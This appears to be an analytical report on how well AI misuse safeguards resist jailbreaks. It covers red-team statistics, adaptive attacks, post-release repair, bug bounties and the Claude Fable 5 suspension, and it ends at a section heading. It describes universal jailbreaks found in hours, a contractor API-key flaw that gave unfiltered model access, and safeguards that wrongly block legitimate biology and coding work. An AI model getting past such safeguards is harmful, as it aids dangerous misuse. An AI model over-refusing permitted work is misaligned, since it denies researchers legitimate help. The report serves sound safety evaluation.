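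The most popular place to add a new obstacle is the purchase of synthetic DNA. According to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, by the US think tank IFP, the seller learns from an order what the customer wants and who the customer is, so it can stop a dangerous shipment and report the buyer. IFP counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work on this full-time, which is a strong argument for spending more on it, whatever one thinks of AI safeguards. DNA screening also works regardless of which model the attacker used. The newsletter ChinaTalk makes this point about Chinese models, many of which people can download and run without the developer's filters.

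Developers mostly agree that DNA screening should improve. SlashGear's *Tech Leaders Say AI-Created Bioweapons Are Getting Too Easy To Make* reports that executives from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have joined calls for a US law requiring it. Christine Wormuth, who heads the Nuclear Threat Initiative, signed an open letter with the same demand. But developers reply that screening should supplement safeguards on the model. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* supports this view. It identifies AI safeguards and DNA screening as two critical choke points and argues that no single measure is enough.

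The robustness objection also applies to screening. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* reports that sellers could patch their tools to catch most sequences disguised with current AI, but calls it an open question whether this will last as AI design tools improve. Cyberattacks are even harder to stop this way, because a hacker doesn't have to order anything from a laboratory. The nearest equivalent is fixing vulnerable software, and defenders want to use the strongest models for that.

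Developers can also reply that AI models' capabilities have changed since 2024, when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that information on creating pathogens was readily available online. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) claims that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user capabilities they couldn't find anywhere else. If so, which questions the model will answer matters more than it did in 2024. But this is the company's own assessment, and Guerra notes that nobody can safely test the whole process of making a weapon.

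A 2024 reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, sensibly argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the wider world, depending on the particular harm.

### The safeguards cost too much

The developers' calculation of expected harm leaves out the harm that people would have prevented with the model if the safeguards hadn't blocked them. Vaccine researchers and security engineers, for example, reduce the same kinds of harm that the safeguards are meant to reduce. If a safeguard prevents ten units of harm from attackers but stops defenders from preventing four, the net reduction is six units, but the calculation gives ten.

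Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bug bounty, has made this case most forcefully for cybersecurity. The government had acted against Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of its cyber safeguards, and Anthropic asked her to read the research. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that the behaviour at issue was ordinary defensive work. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and she thinks that removing a model's ability to help with this always makes it worse at defence.

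Moussouris also cites the 1990s, when the US government treated strong encryption as a munition, so browsers shipped with weak encryption, which attackers exploited. She concludes in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that "over-controlling dual-use technology only weakens your own side". She wants to remove only the safeguards most likely to obstruct defenders and raise computing costs. According to CyberScoop, dozens of cybersecurity experts signed an open letter asking the government to restore access to Fable 5. The letter opposed the export controls, so it is evidence that experts want the model for defence, but not that they all share her view of Anthropic's classifiers.

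Biologists have similar complaints. In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a researcher calls the safeguards important but asks what happens when they also restrict work aimed at preventing disease. The usual answer is trusted access. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, an academic objects that it could favour selected institutions and leave out scientists in Brazil and elsewhere. These individual complaints don't show how common the problem is. Still, Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, who had just joined Anthropic, also found Fable 5's launch safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

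Anthropic says it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because misuse could be catastrophic, and that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. Blocked users get an answer from a less capable model. By August the company had reduced biology blocks by about 85% in its own testing, but it admitted that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

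The point about delay is persuasive, because the alternative to a heavily restricted model may be no model for a while. But it justifies only a temporary restriction. The longer the restriction lasts, the more the case depends on trusted access reaching the people who need it. Amodei told an audience in June that AI companies could build on the protocols pharmaceutical firms already have for dangerous materials. That would help large companies sooner than small university laboratories.

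### Where the objections conflict

A classifier has to draw a line between requests it allows and requests it blocks. When a developer widens its safety margin, it moves that line to catch more attackers, which also blocks more legitimate users. The robustness objection is a reason to widen the margin, and the cost objection is a reason to narrow it.

Fable 5 shows the conflict in practice. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company trained a new classifier to block the reported bypass, and that it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had warned that a fix would do this. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) describes a similar conflict in biology. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, thought the safeguards one company added after his tests were insufficient, while other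 scientists feared that tighter limits would hold back medicine.

The argument about context can support loosening the safeguards if other models already offer the same help, or tightening them if harmless-looking requests could add up to a weapon.

Developers can ease the conflict by building a classifier that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests more accurately, as Anthropic says it did for biology in August, or by finding out more about who is asking. Neither removes the trade-off, so a critic who makes all three objections still has to say which requests should be blocked.

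### The questions in dispute

Hardly anyone in this debate claims that safeguards are perfect or that developers should remove them all. The real disagreements are over these questions:

1. How much can red-teaming before release tell us about attacks that nobody has tried yet?
2. Once a model is public, can developers find and repair breaks before an attacker finishes a harmful project?
3. Which jailbreaks are serious enough to justify withdrawing a model?
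4. Can safeguards stop a harmful project if every request in it looks harmless?
5. How much legitimate science do false positives block, and what gaps do developers leave in order to block less?
6. Do the safeguards still work when customers have fine-tuning access, which lets them train the model further on their own data?
7. How much do safeguards on one company's model achieve when people can download another with similar abilities?
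8. Can anyone turn hours of evasion effort into a credible estimate of harm?

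## How much red-teaming can show before release

The best result a developer can hope for before release is that skilled people spent a long time looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. How strongly this suggests that attackers won't find one either depends partly on simple arithmetic and partly on a much less certain assumption, that an hour of a tester's time is like an hour of an attacker's.

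### What a clean test rules out

Suppose that people who attack a safeguard find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and that success in one hour doesn't affect success in the next. The chance of finding none in T hours is then

P(none) = exp(−λT)

A clean test, in which red-teamers find no successful attacks, is unlikely if the rate at which they find them is high. Statisticians usually reject any rate that would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time. At a rate of λ per hour, the probability of a clean test lasting T hours is exp(−λT). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives λT ≈ 3, so the highest rate that still fits a clean test is about 3/T per hour.

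Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours on the final design of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and none of them found a universal jailbreak, which would have had to get sufficiently detailed answers to all eight target questions. The 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of finding one is therefore about 3 per 1,700 hours, or one every 567 hours. At that rate, 1,000 people who each tried for ten hours would find about 18.

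| Hours of testing with no find | Highest rate that fits | Finds in 10,000 attacker hours at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | one per 33 hours | 300 |
| 1,700 | one per 567 hours | 18 |
| 10,000 | one per 3,333 hours | 3 |
| 30,000 | one per 10,000 hours | 1 |

However long a red-team test runs, finding no way past the safeguards can't rule out that attackers who spend the same number of hours would have a chance of success as high as 95%.

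The limit is pessimistic, though, and the true rate could be zero. A best guess also depends on what you believed before the test. After T hours without a find, someone who had thought all rates equally plausible should put the chance of at least one find in the next H hours at H/(T + H). For 10,000 further hours after 1,700 without a find, that is 85%. Someone who leaned towards low rates from the start would get a smaller number (62% with one standard choice, the Jeffreys prior). So even after 1,700 hours of testing, the estimate still depends a lot on prior beliefs.

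The same testers also found one lesser break, which got the model to answer at least six of the eight questions. Finding one break raises the upper limit on the rate to about 4.7/T, or roughly one such break per 360 hours.

### Why attackers don't fit the formula

Red-teamers' skill varies too much to assume that they all find jailbreaks at the same constant rate. In Anthropic's earlier public challenge, 339 people got past the first question and only four answered all eight. Suppose a red team has 100 people, of whom two can each find a universal jailbreak every 50 hours on average and the other 98 never will. If everyone works for 17 hours, the team puts in 1,700 hours, but only 34 of those come from people who could find a universal jailbreak, and there is a 51% chance that the team finds none. The 3/T limit is still correct for the team's average hour, but it doesn't apply to ten attackers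 as skilled as those two, who would find a jailbreak in about five hours.

Hours are a poor unit for measuring automated attacks. OpenAI used 700,000 GPU hours to search for attacks on GPT-5.6, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives about 200,000 for one measured part of the search on its successor. The second figure leaves out the computing used by the attacking programs, which had also become more efficient. The smaller number could therefore easily represent the more thorough search, and neither number can be converted into hours of human effort.

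The formula gives the number of jailbreaks found, but attackers who share their finds need only one. If 100 people each spent ten hours a week searching, then at the limit of one universal jailbreak per 567 hours, they would find the first after about four days, and anyone who heard of it could use it without searching.

Some differences favour the testers. OpenAI let outside testers of GPT-5.6 read the safety monitor's reasoning and see the classifiers' verdicts during testing, and a real attacker would see neither. Attackers also risk losing their accounts. The limit could therefore be too high for an ordinary user and far too low for an organised team.

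### What the tests leave out

A red team can find failures only in the subjects it tests. Developers have concentrated on biology, and some protections cover only one subject. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that, even within a subject, coverage was patchy and models sometimes answered harmful requests without a jailbreak. A good result on eight or ten target questions is weak evidence about questions that weren't tested.

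Red-teaming results also depend on what counts as a successful jailbreak. Four private firms looked for jailbreaks in Astra. OpenAI rated each attempt by how much forbidden behaviour it unlocked and then, for cyber, by how well the jailbroken model still performed on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. None of the firms found a jailbreak that met the criteria, but one that helped someone steal passwords and didn't help with browser flaws might not have met them. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop attacks on software, and the company added protections against them.

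OpenAI prefers to hire firms that have tested several of its models, because they already know its policies and build up their methods over time. This is sensible, but experienced testers can also repeat the same kinds of attack, and a regular contractor has an incentive to keep OpenAI as a client. OpenAI's description of the four firms' work on Astra doesn't give the total hours they spent, so outsiders can't calculate even the 3/T limit. The equivalent testing of GPT-5.6 began about five weeks before release, while attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is available.

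Automated graders can make safeguards look weaker than they are as well as stronger. A grader that sometimes flags safe answers as unsafe is more likely to do so at least once when testers make many attempts. A model passes OpenAI's adaptive jailbreak test only if it avoids giving an unsafe answer in every attack. With 100 attacks and a grader that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, a perfect model would fail 63% of the time. OpenAI warns that, for this reason, scores vary more as the number of attacks grows. Even an answer correctly graded as unsafe may be useless to an attacker. The UK AI Security Institute cautions that its measure of compliance doesn't show whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could follow it.

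Developers keep changing the safeguards during testing, so they may release a version that no outsider has attacked. This happened with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), experts at the Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including tasks in which the model acts over many turns. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. But the version it gave the Institute had a configuration problem, so the Institute could not verify that the final safeguards worked.

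OpenAI reports that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its other outside testing. This shows that the repairs worked against attacks the company already knew about. The more important question is whether the Institute could have broken in again with another six hours, and the configuration problem left that unanswered.

### Fixed attack lists and attackers who adapt

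OpenAI says Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreak attempts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both figures come from a fixed list of prompts. Attacking models, including GPT-Red, which OpenAI trained for the purpose, wrote the prompts to beat older GPT models. OpenAI then tried them on each model with the classifiers and other production safeguards switched off. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in the table below, are cheaper models from the same family as Astra.

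| Requests refused | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk biology | 5.8% | 85.8% | 73.8% | 97.3% |
| Severe biology | 10.3% | 81.3% | 73.0% | 98.2% |
| Cyber | 59.0% | 79.8% | 87.5% | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on biology in this test, but it avoided an unsafe answer to 94.3% of severe biological requests in a different OpenAI test. The prompts explain most of the difference. Attacks designed to beat older models will make those models score badly and a newer one score well. Somebody might be able to write a list of prompts that works equally well against Astra, and this test can't show how long that would take.

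Still, chance can't explain Astra's improvement on cyber, where its 95% confidence interval is 88–94%, compared with 54–64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, which suggests that Astra learned something more general than one attacker's style. However, part of an improvement like this can come from refusing more requests of every kind. Luna did better than the more capable GPT-6 Sol on cyber, and OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests as well.

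A refusal rate for single prompts is also a poor measure of how well a model resists repeated attempts. If every new prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of working on Astra, an attacker would have roughly even odds of at least one success in eight tries. Real attempts aren't independent, and the other safeguards would stop many of them, but attackers learn from their failures.

OpenAI therefore ran a separate test in which the attacker reads the model's answers and changes its approach over several turns. Astra improved on the earlier models here too, against attackers quite unlike those used in its training. This is better evidence than the fixed list, and published research gives a good reason to insist on it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences, most of which had originally been reported to allow almost no successful attacks. Adaptive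 attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time, so a low success rate against a fixed list had been a very bad guide to how they would fare. The study tested individual defences rather than a company's full set of layers, so the 90% figure should not be read as a forecast for Astra.

### What outside testers have found

The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and the jailbroken models answered forbidden questions roughly as accurately as similar models with no safeguards. Its report covers models released up to October 2025.

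Xander Davies of the Institute described a more encouraging result. Attacks using requests about biological misuse went from taking experts ten minutes to taking over seven hours, about 40 times as long. However, the experts spent the ten minutes finding and applying a weakness that was already public, and the seven hours inventing a new jailbreak. The ratio therefore partly reflects whether someone else had already done the work.

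Each figure also comes from a single success. If the time needed to break a model varies as randomly as the formula assumes, one pair of times with a ratio of 42 is consistent with a true ratio anywhere from about 1.1 to 1,600. Experts' times probably vary less than that. Even so, the comparison is good evidence that the later model was harder to break, but not of how much harder.

The 40-fold rise also can't be applied to AI models in general. Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended subjects, and basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some other recent models. In data from a public attack competition, the UK AI Security Institute found that models' general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack. This fits Davies's view that spending on safeguards matters more.

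#### GPT-5.6

Before GPT-5.6 came out in July 2026, the Institute tested it in rounds, reporting jailbreaks to OpenAI and attacking again after OpenAI changed the safeguards. The Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, and they often took only hours to develop. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing attacks on them, with no apparent loss of ability on public hacking benchmarks. The Institute had the same access to the monitor as other testers, and it also had the exact wording of OpenAI's policies. OpenAI worked to block each reported jailbreak before launch, but the Institute expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

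A series of rounds is more informative than a single test. If there were only a few weaknesses and the repairs were removing them, each new jailbreak should take longer to find than the last. OpenAI doesn't give times for the separate rounds, but its phrase "often within hours" suggests that the weaknesses were not running out.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, published a very different result at the end of July. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports tests, run under identical conditions on four models, that measured how much an attacker would have to pay to jailbreak each one reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 withstood the attacks, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300.

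GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's attacks but not the Institute's. Both results can be right, since OpenAI worked on the reported jailbreaks before release and the Institute had a lot of inside information. But a reader who knew of only one result would badly misjudge how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. The contrast between the four models is more reliable, because FAR.AI treated them all alike.

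#### GPT-6 Astra

Astra's results look better than those of either predecessor. Four firms found no qualifying jailbreak. OpenAI also tried old cyber jailbreaks and systematic variations on known attacks, and none succeeded on the benchmark. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra's safeguards with requests it had sorted in advance. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio wanted refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and answered 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. About one in six of the requests it should have refused still got a substantive answer, though SecureBio noted when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol that such answers vary widely in risk.

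OpenAI's account of the outside testing of Astra's safeguards does not include any rounds by the Institute, which had broken the safeguards of both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. The change from a universal jailbreak in every round to none therefore coincides with a change of testers. Astra may well be much harder to break, but running the Institute's earlier test on it would show this most clearly.

#### Cisco's tests

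In July 2026, researchers at Cisco, a networking and security company, reported much worse results. They got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation, according to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, which relies on a Wall Street Journal report. Across 15 models from five companies, the attacks succeeded between 8% and 88% of the time.

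The Next Web doesn't say which model had which rate, or what counted as a success. A successful attack might have produced a laboratory procedure or only something closer to an encyclopaedia entry. The wide range fits the Institute's finding that protection varies greatly between systems. But the figures aren't enough to refute any particular developer's argument, because a model that gives some answers may not give detailed help with a whole project.

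### Whether rising effort is enough

Developers can reply that a rise from ten minutes to seven hours supports their argument, which depends on how much effort an attack takes. The UK AI Security Institute is sympathetic to this view and expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack. It also thinks that strong safeguards on the most capable models can create an "adaptation buffer", a period between when defenders learn of a dangerous capability and when malicious people can easily use it.

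This is a good reply to the claim that every jailbreak proves safeguards are useless. But the developers' case also depends on how much effort a jailbreak takes. In the invented example from earlier, where about 37% of would-be attackers would persist for 100 hours, an extra seven hours would prevent only about 7% of successful attacks. If a novice needed 50 times as long as an expert, the 350-hour delay would prevent 97%. The argument could be very weak or very strong depending on how much longer novices take than experts, and here the Institute offers an expectation rather than a measurement.

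The seven hours were also spent inventing a jailbreak, and copying one can take much less effort, as the Institute's ten-minute jailbreak shows.

### A test that could decide the matter

A better test would start with a falsifiable claim, such as that skilled attackers need at least 1,000 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak in the system a developer plans to release. By the 3/T rule, the developer would need 3,000 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak being found to support this claim. It would also have to release the version that passed, or repeat the test after changing it.

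The testers should include novices, professional red-teamers and a team with inside information, and the developer should publish how many hours each tester spent, including those who gave up. That would measure the gap between novices and experts directly. All testers should be allowed to use automated tools and any jailbreak they can find or buy, within a fixed budget. The people who build the safeguards shouldn't see the target questions in advance, and human specialists should check a sample of the grader's decisions, including both answers it passed and answers it flagged.

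Two teams that work separately could estimate how many jailbreaks they have both missed. Suppose one team finds ten and the other finds eight, with four in common. The second team has found 40% of the first team's jailbreaks. If it has also found 40% of all jailbreaks, there are about 20, including about six that neither team has found. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate would probably be too low, since both teams would tend to find the easy ones, but it would be more informative than a statement that the developer had fixed all known problems.

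The most useful figure would be how long the same team, with the same access, takes to find another universal jailbreak after each repair. If that time rose from six hours to 60 and then to 600, the developer would have strong evidence that its safeguards were becoming hard to break. If the team found another within a day every time, the repairs would only be removing individual attacks from a large supply. OpenAI and the Institute already work in rounds, so they could record and publish these times.

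Comparing companies would also require an agreed definition of a serious jailbreak. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with other companies on a common rating system. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, has now released the first version of a framework for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks, as Kumari reports in *Explained*. If developers used it in their pre-release tests and published the ratings, "no serious jailbreak found" would at least mean the same thing for each model.

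## Breaks found after release and how fast they are repaired

The argument that safeguards prevent misuse can still hold after someone breaks a released model's safeguards, if the developer finds and repairs the break before an attacker gets enough help to cause severe harm. Anthropic's policy in May 2025 required the company to show that it could find and repair breaks quickly enough to keep the system from meaningfully increasing anyone's ability to cause a catastrophe.

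An attacker can use a jailbreak until the developer learns of it and finishes the repair. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) discusses when repairs might be quick enough. It helps if most people who find jailbreaks mean no harm and use methods similar to those of malicious attackers, because the developer then hears about a method early. It also helps if people try a jailbreak on trivial requests, such as getting the model to swear, before they try it on dangerous ones.

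### From report to repair

When a developer learns of a jailbreak, its staff first reproduce it. They then generate similar examples and train a new version of the classifier on them. Next, they run a regression test to check that the new version still stops older attacks and doesn't block many more harmless requests. Finally, they deploy the new version and, ideally, ask outsiders to attack it again.

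Anthropic reported in 2025 that it could train a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one or two hours, but deploying it sometimes took days. Training is therefore a small part of the one to ten days Anthropic allows for a simple repair.

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, give more detailed timings for a product sold by Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company that employs some of them. The product is a small classifier that screens requests to a customer's AI model and the model's answers. Sangfor's staff used to spend 40 to 90 hours on each new threat. A largely automated system now takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work.

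| Step | Published time | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the break and collect examples | about 2 hours | Sangfor |
| Generate and check training examples | about 8 hours | Sangfor |
| Train a new classifier | 30–40 minutes | Anthropic |
| Train a new classifier | about 6 hours, plus 8 if it needs correcting | Sangfor |
| Evaluate it | 1–2 hours | Anthropic |
| Put it into service | days in some cases | Anthropic |

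Between April and June 2026, Sangfor's system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the remaining one, an attack in a language with little training data, and staff took over. The threats included help with gambling and false claims about territory, and the system handles only single requests or single exchanges. Its speed is therefore weak evidence about biological misuse, where an attacker might spread a project over months of conversation.

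The times in the table don't include the period before anyone noticed the break or any retest by outsiders. Such a retest doesn't always happen. For example, as the previous section described, a configuration problem kept the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) from verifying the final safeguards on GPT-5.5.

### Breaks since the first biological safeguards

Anthropic's bug bounty and other red-teaming had found several jailbreaks of its biological safeguards by the time they went live in May 2025. Anthropic said that it had an effective fix for each, and that in most cases the answers the jailbreaks produced were much worse than an unguarded model's. It also predicted that a highly effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available on about 10–20% of days, or fewer.

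If each such jailbreak stayed open for five days, the prediction would allow a new one every 25 to 50 days. Most of the time, no public jailbreak would be available, and Anthropic expects an attacker to need repeated advice as the work goes on. But someone who could write out all their questions in advance would only have to wait until a jailbreak was available.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a longer series of repairs. The company says UK AISI began attacking its biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded by changing the product's software, changing how it enforced its policies, and training its classifiers further. Towards the end, UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques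 to find universal jailbreaks, and developing them set off many moderation flags, which would probably have led to a ban for an ordinary user.

In February 2026, UK AISI announced in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that it had developed universal jailbreaks against two of the strongest defences in use, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. It had told both companies beforehand, and both had developed specific mitigations and were still testing them with AISI.

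The research took months, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the result even with UK AISI's help. Anthropic designed its classifiers to stop less skilled attackers. OpenAI had also exempted UK AISI's accounts from bans, and a normal account would probably have been banned after repeated flags. So the finding is strong evidence that experts could still break these classifiers after release, but weaker evidence that a novice could get past all the layers. UK AISI thinks improving the classifiers may not be enough against this kind of attack, and recommends monitoring that looks for suspicious patterns across many requests.

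#### Bounties after release

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay outsiders to keep looking for breaks after a model is released. OpenAI announced its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) in September of that year, after releasing the model. In July 2026, it turned its biology bounty into an ongoing private programme and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* also covers released systems, and anyone can report a universal jailbreak for biological threats through a form on the company's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page (2026).

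A bounty works only if it pays enough. Anthropic calculated that its top reward of $26,000 came to $520 an hour for a jailbreak that took a skilled person 50 hours. It planned to watch black markets for signs that jailbreaks were worth more than the reward, because a finder might then sell one instead of reporting it. OpenAI's higher reward may mean that jailbreaks have become harder to find, or only that OpenAI wants more people to look.

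Outsiders learn little from these programmes about how often the safeguards fail. OpenAI's July 2025 bounty required participants to keep every prompt, answer and finding confidential. Confidentiality makes sense for a jailbreak that still works, but publishing a count of successful reports would help attackers much less than publishing the prompts. OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty and handles them in private campaigns.

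### Attacks the developer doesn't see

A fast repair does little to prevent misuse if the flaw is discovered late. In April 2026, an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an API key, which let them use models outside their assigned work. According to Constantin's account of the company's August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the route had already been open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no biological classifiers to block answers.

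The contractor conversations that Anthropic left unfiltered for eleven months were even harder to discover. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off logging, so the conversations never reached the monitors. About 50,000 people had access, and the outside vendors who vetted them often lacked checks that could have stopped a malicious person.

When Anthropic found the problem, it had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming, and staff who read those 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring, though the result depends on one model having spotted the dangerous conversations among about 133 million exchanges.

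Anthropic could search for misuse months later only because it still had the raw conversations. Business customers often want an AI company to delete their data quickly, but deletion makes such a search impossible. For Fable 5, Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, it says this hurts its relations with customers but lets it investigate and mitigate jailbreaks. Thirty days should be enough to study a jailbreak that a monitor flags promptly. But if a weapons project ran for three months and nobody noticed until the end, Anthropic might have only the last month's conversations.

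Monitoring finds some misuse. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* covers five cases of dual-use biological research from Anthropic's September 2026 threat report. Anthropic banned accounts and strengthened its safeguards in response. To learn what its monitors miss, a developer needs to know about attacks from another source. Anthropic uses its bounty for this, checking whether its monitors detect participants who break the classifiers. If they detected 18 of 20 breaks, for example, a first estimate of the detection rate would be 90%. But real attackers may try harder to avoid detection than bounty participants, who plan to report their success anyway.

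Outsiders also depend on the developer to admit failures. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report didn't cover the contractor platforms, and the company has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low. It thinks the discovery makes it more likely that similar problems exist. The blogger thezvi credited Anthropic for voluntarily revealing alarming information, but noted that his favourable view assumes the company isn't leaving out the worst. Counts of disclosed incidents are a bad way to compare developers, because a company that disclosed nothing would look safer to a careless reader.

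### Repairing more than one example

If a repair blocks only the exact prompt in a report, an attacker can change a few words and continue. Peng and colleagues therefore tested whether a developer could block a whole type of attack after seeing one example. They had a language model write 1,000 variations for each of six types of jailbreak, then used the variations to train a classifier that screens requests.

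Averaged over three protected models, attacks of the same types then succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before, and modified versions succeeded less than 1/15 as often. When the researchers trained the classifier on the original examples without the variations, about 12% of attacks in the combined tests still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when they used the full set.

Anthropic tried the same method on about 16,000 prompts from people who had attacked its first classifiers. It trained on variations of the earlier half and tested on the later half, where the attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Real people wrote these attacks, which makes the result more convincing than one from published jailbreaks. But the attackers were targeting the old classifiers, so the test can't show how quickly they would have found a way past the new ones. Peng and colleagues had already warned that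 attackers who knew about a rapid-response system might design attacks around it.

Researchers have since moved from single repairs to classifiers that keep learning. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a classifier that learned from ten types of attack in turn and still blocked the earlier ones. The classifier updates when it detects unusual requests, so it may not adapt to harmful requests that look ordinary. When Ming and colleagues tested it on two new kinds of misinformation, it detected nothing unusual and never adapted.

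Sangfor's system looks for groups of requests about subjects missing from its training data. Reports of failures also come from customers, researchers and an in-house red team. A person still has to confirm each new threat. Ming and colleagues keep this step because it makes it harder for attackers to corrupt the system with misleading examples. The system is retrained from scratch on old and new threats together, so new repairs don't undo earlier ones. It scored 96.7 out of 100 on the first new threat after the repair for that threat, and 96.2 after five more repairs.

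Some weaknesses need a new design instead of more examples. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how one universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards against the whole class of attack. The company allows weeks or months for this kind of repair, and its draft severity scale lets it rate a jailbreak as more serious if it has no fix in the near term.

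### Why retraining differs from a software patch

Software companies also release products with unknown flaws and repair them later, and developers often compare jailbreaks with software bugs. Some breaks in AI systems are bugs. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The full attack combined these flaws with a way of misleading the AI and worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The setting that disabled Anthropic's classifiers on contractor traffic was also an ordinary software fault, which engineers can correct and check.

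A classifier learns from examples where to divide harmful requests from harmless ones, so developers repair it by retraining it to move that boundary, not by removing a faulty line of code. The new boundary may block the reported jailbreak and thousands of variations, but there are too many possible requests to check them all. It may also block more legitimate requests. When Anthropic tested its rapid repair, false positives on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, about one more blocked question in every 28. The company thought training on more harmless biology would probably reduce this.

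Software patches are imperfect too, because they can miss related flaws and many users install them late or never. But an AI developer that runs the model on its own servers can protect every user at once, and it can ban an account while it works on the classifier. Retraining can therefore greatly reduce risk even if it never removes the underlying weakness, provided that each new jailbreak takes longer to find than the last.

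### Figures that would settle the dispute

Developers could show whether this is happening by publishing a few figures for every serious break, with the technique left out:

- the time from the first known use of the jailbreak to its discovery, and who discovered it
- the time from discovery to a repair in service, and to a successful retest by outsiders
- how long the same testers then needed to find another jailbreak of the same kind
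- how many more harmless requests the repaired system blocked

Anthropic has published the most on detection and repair, including training and evaluation times, its expectation about public jailbreaks, and the dates of two serious failures on its contractor platforms. Its August 2026 Risk Report also presents evidence on how often highly effective universal jailbreaks were available and how the company dealt with them. OpenAI reports that it repaired ChatGPT Agent in one day, and says in its GPT-5.6 system card that it reproduces, mitigates and retests reported jailbreaks while automated red-teaming continues.

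There is little public evidence on how soon testers can break a repaired system again. UK AISI's work with OpenAI in 2025 suggests that jailbreaks became harder to find over several months of repairs. A year later, UK AISI quickly broke GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards, which suggests that this progress didn't carry over to a new subject and a new model.

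## Which jailbreaks count: the suspension of Claude Fable 5

Before a developer fixes a jailbreak, someone has to decide how serious it is. In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic reached opposite conclusions about a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, and the public lost access to the model for nearly three weeks.

Anthropic and the government disagreed about what would defeat an argument that safeguards prevent misuse. Anthropic had said at launch that people would find some jailbreaks, so its case for releasing Fable 5 allowed for narrow ones and treated universal ones as the main danger. The government treated a single reported bypass as enough to restrict the model.

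### From release to suspension and back

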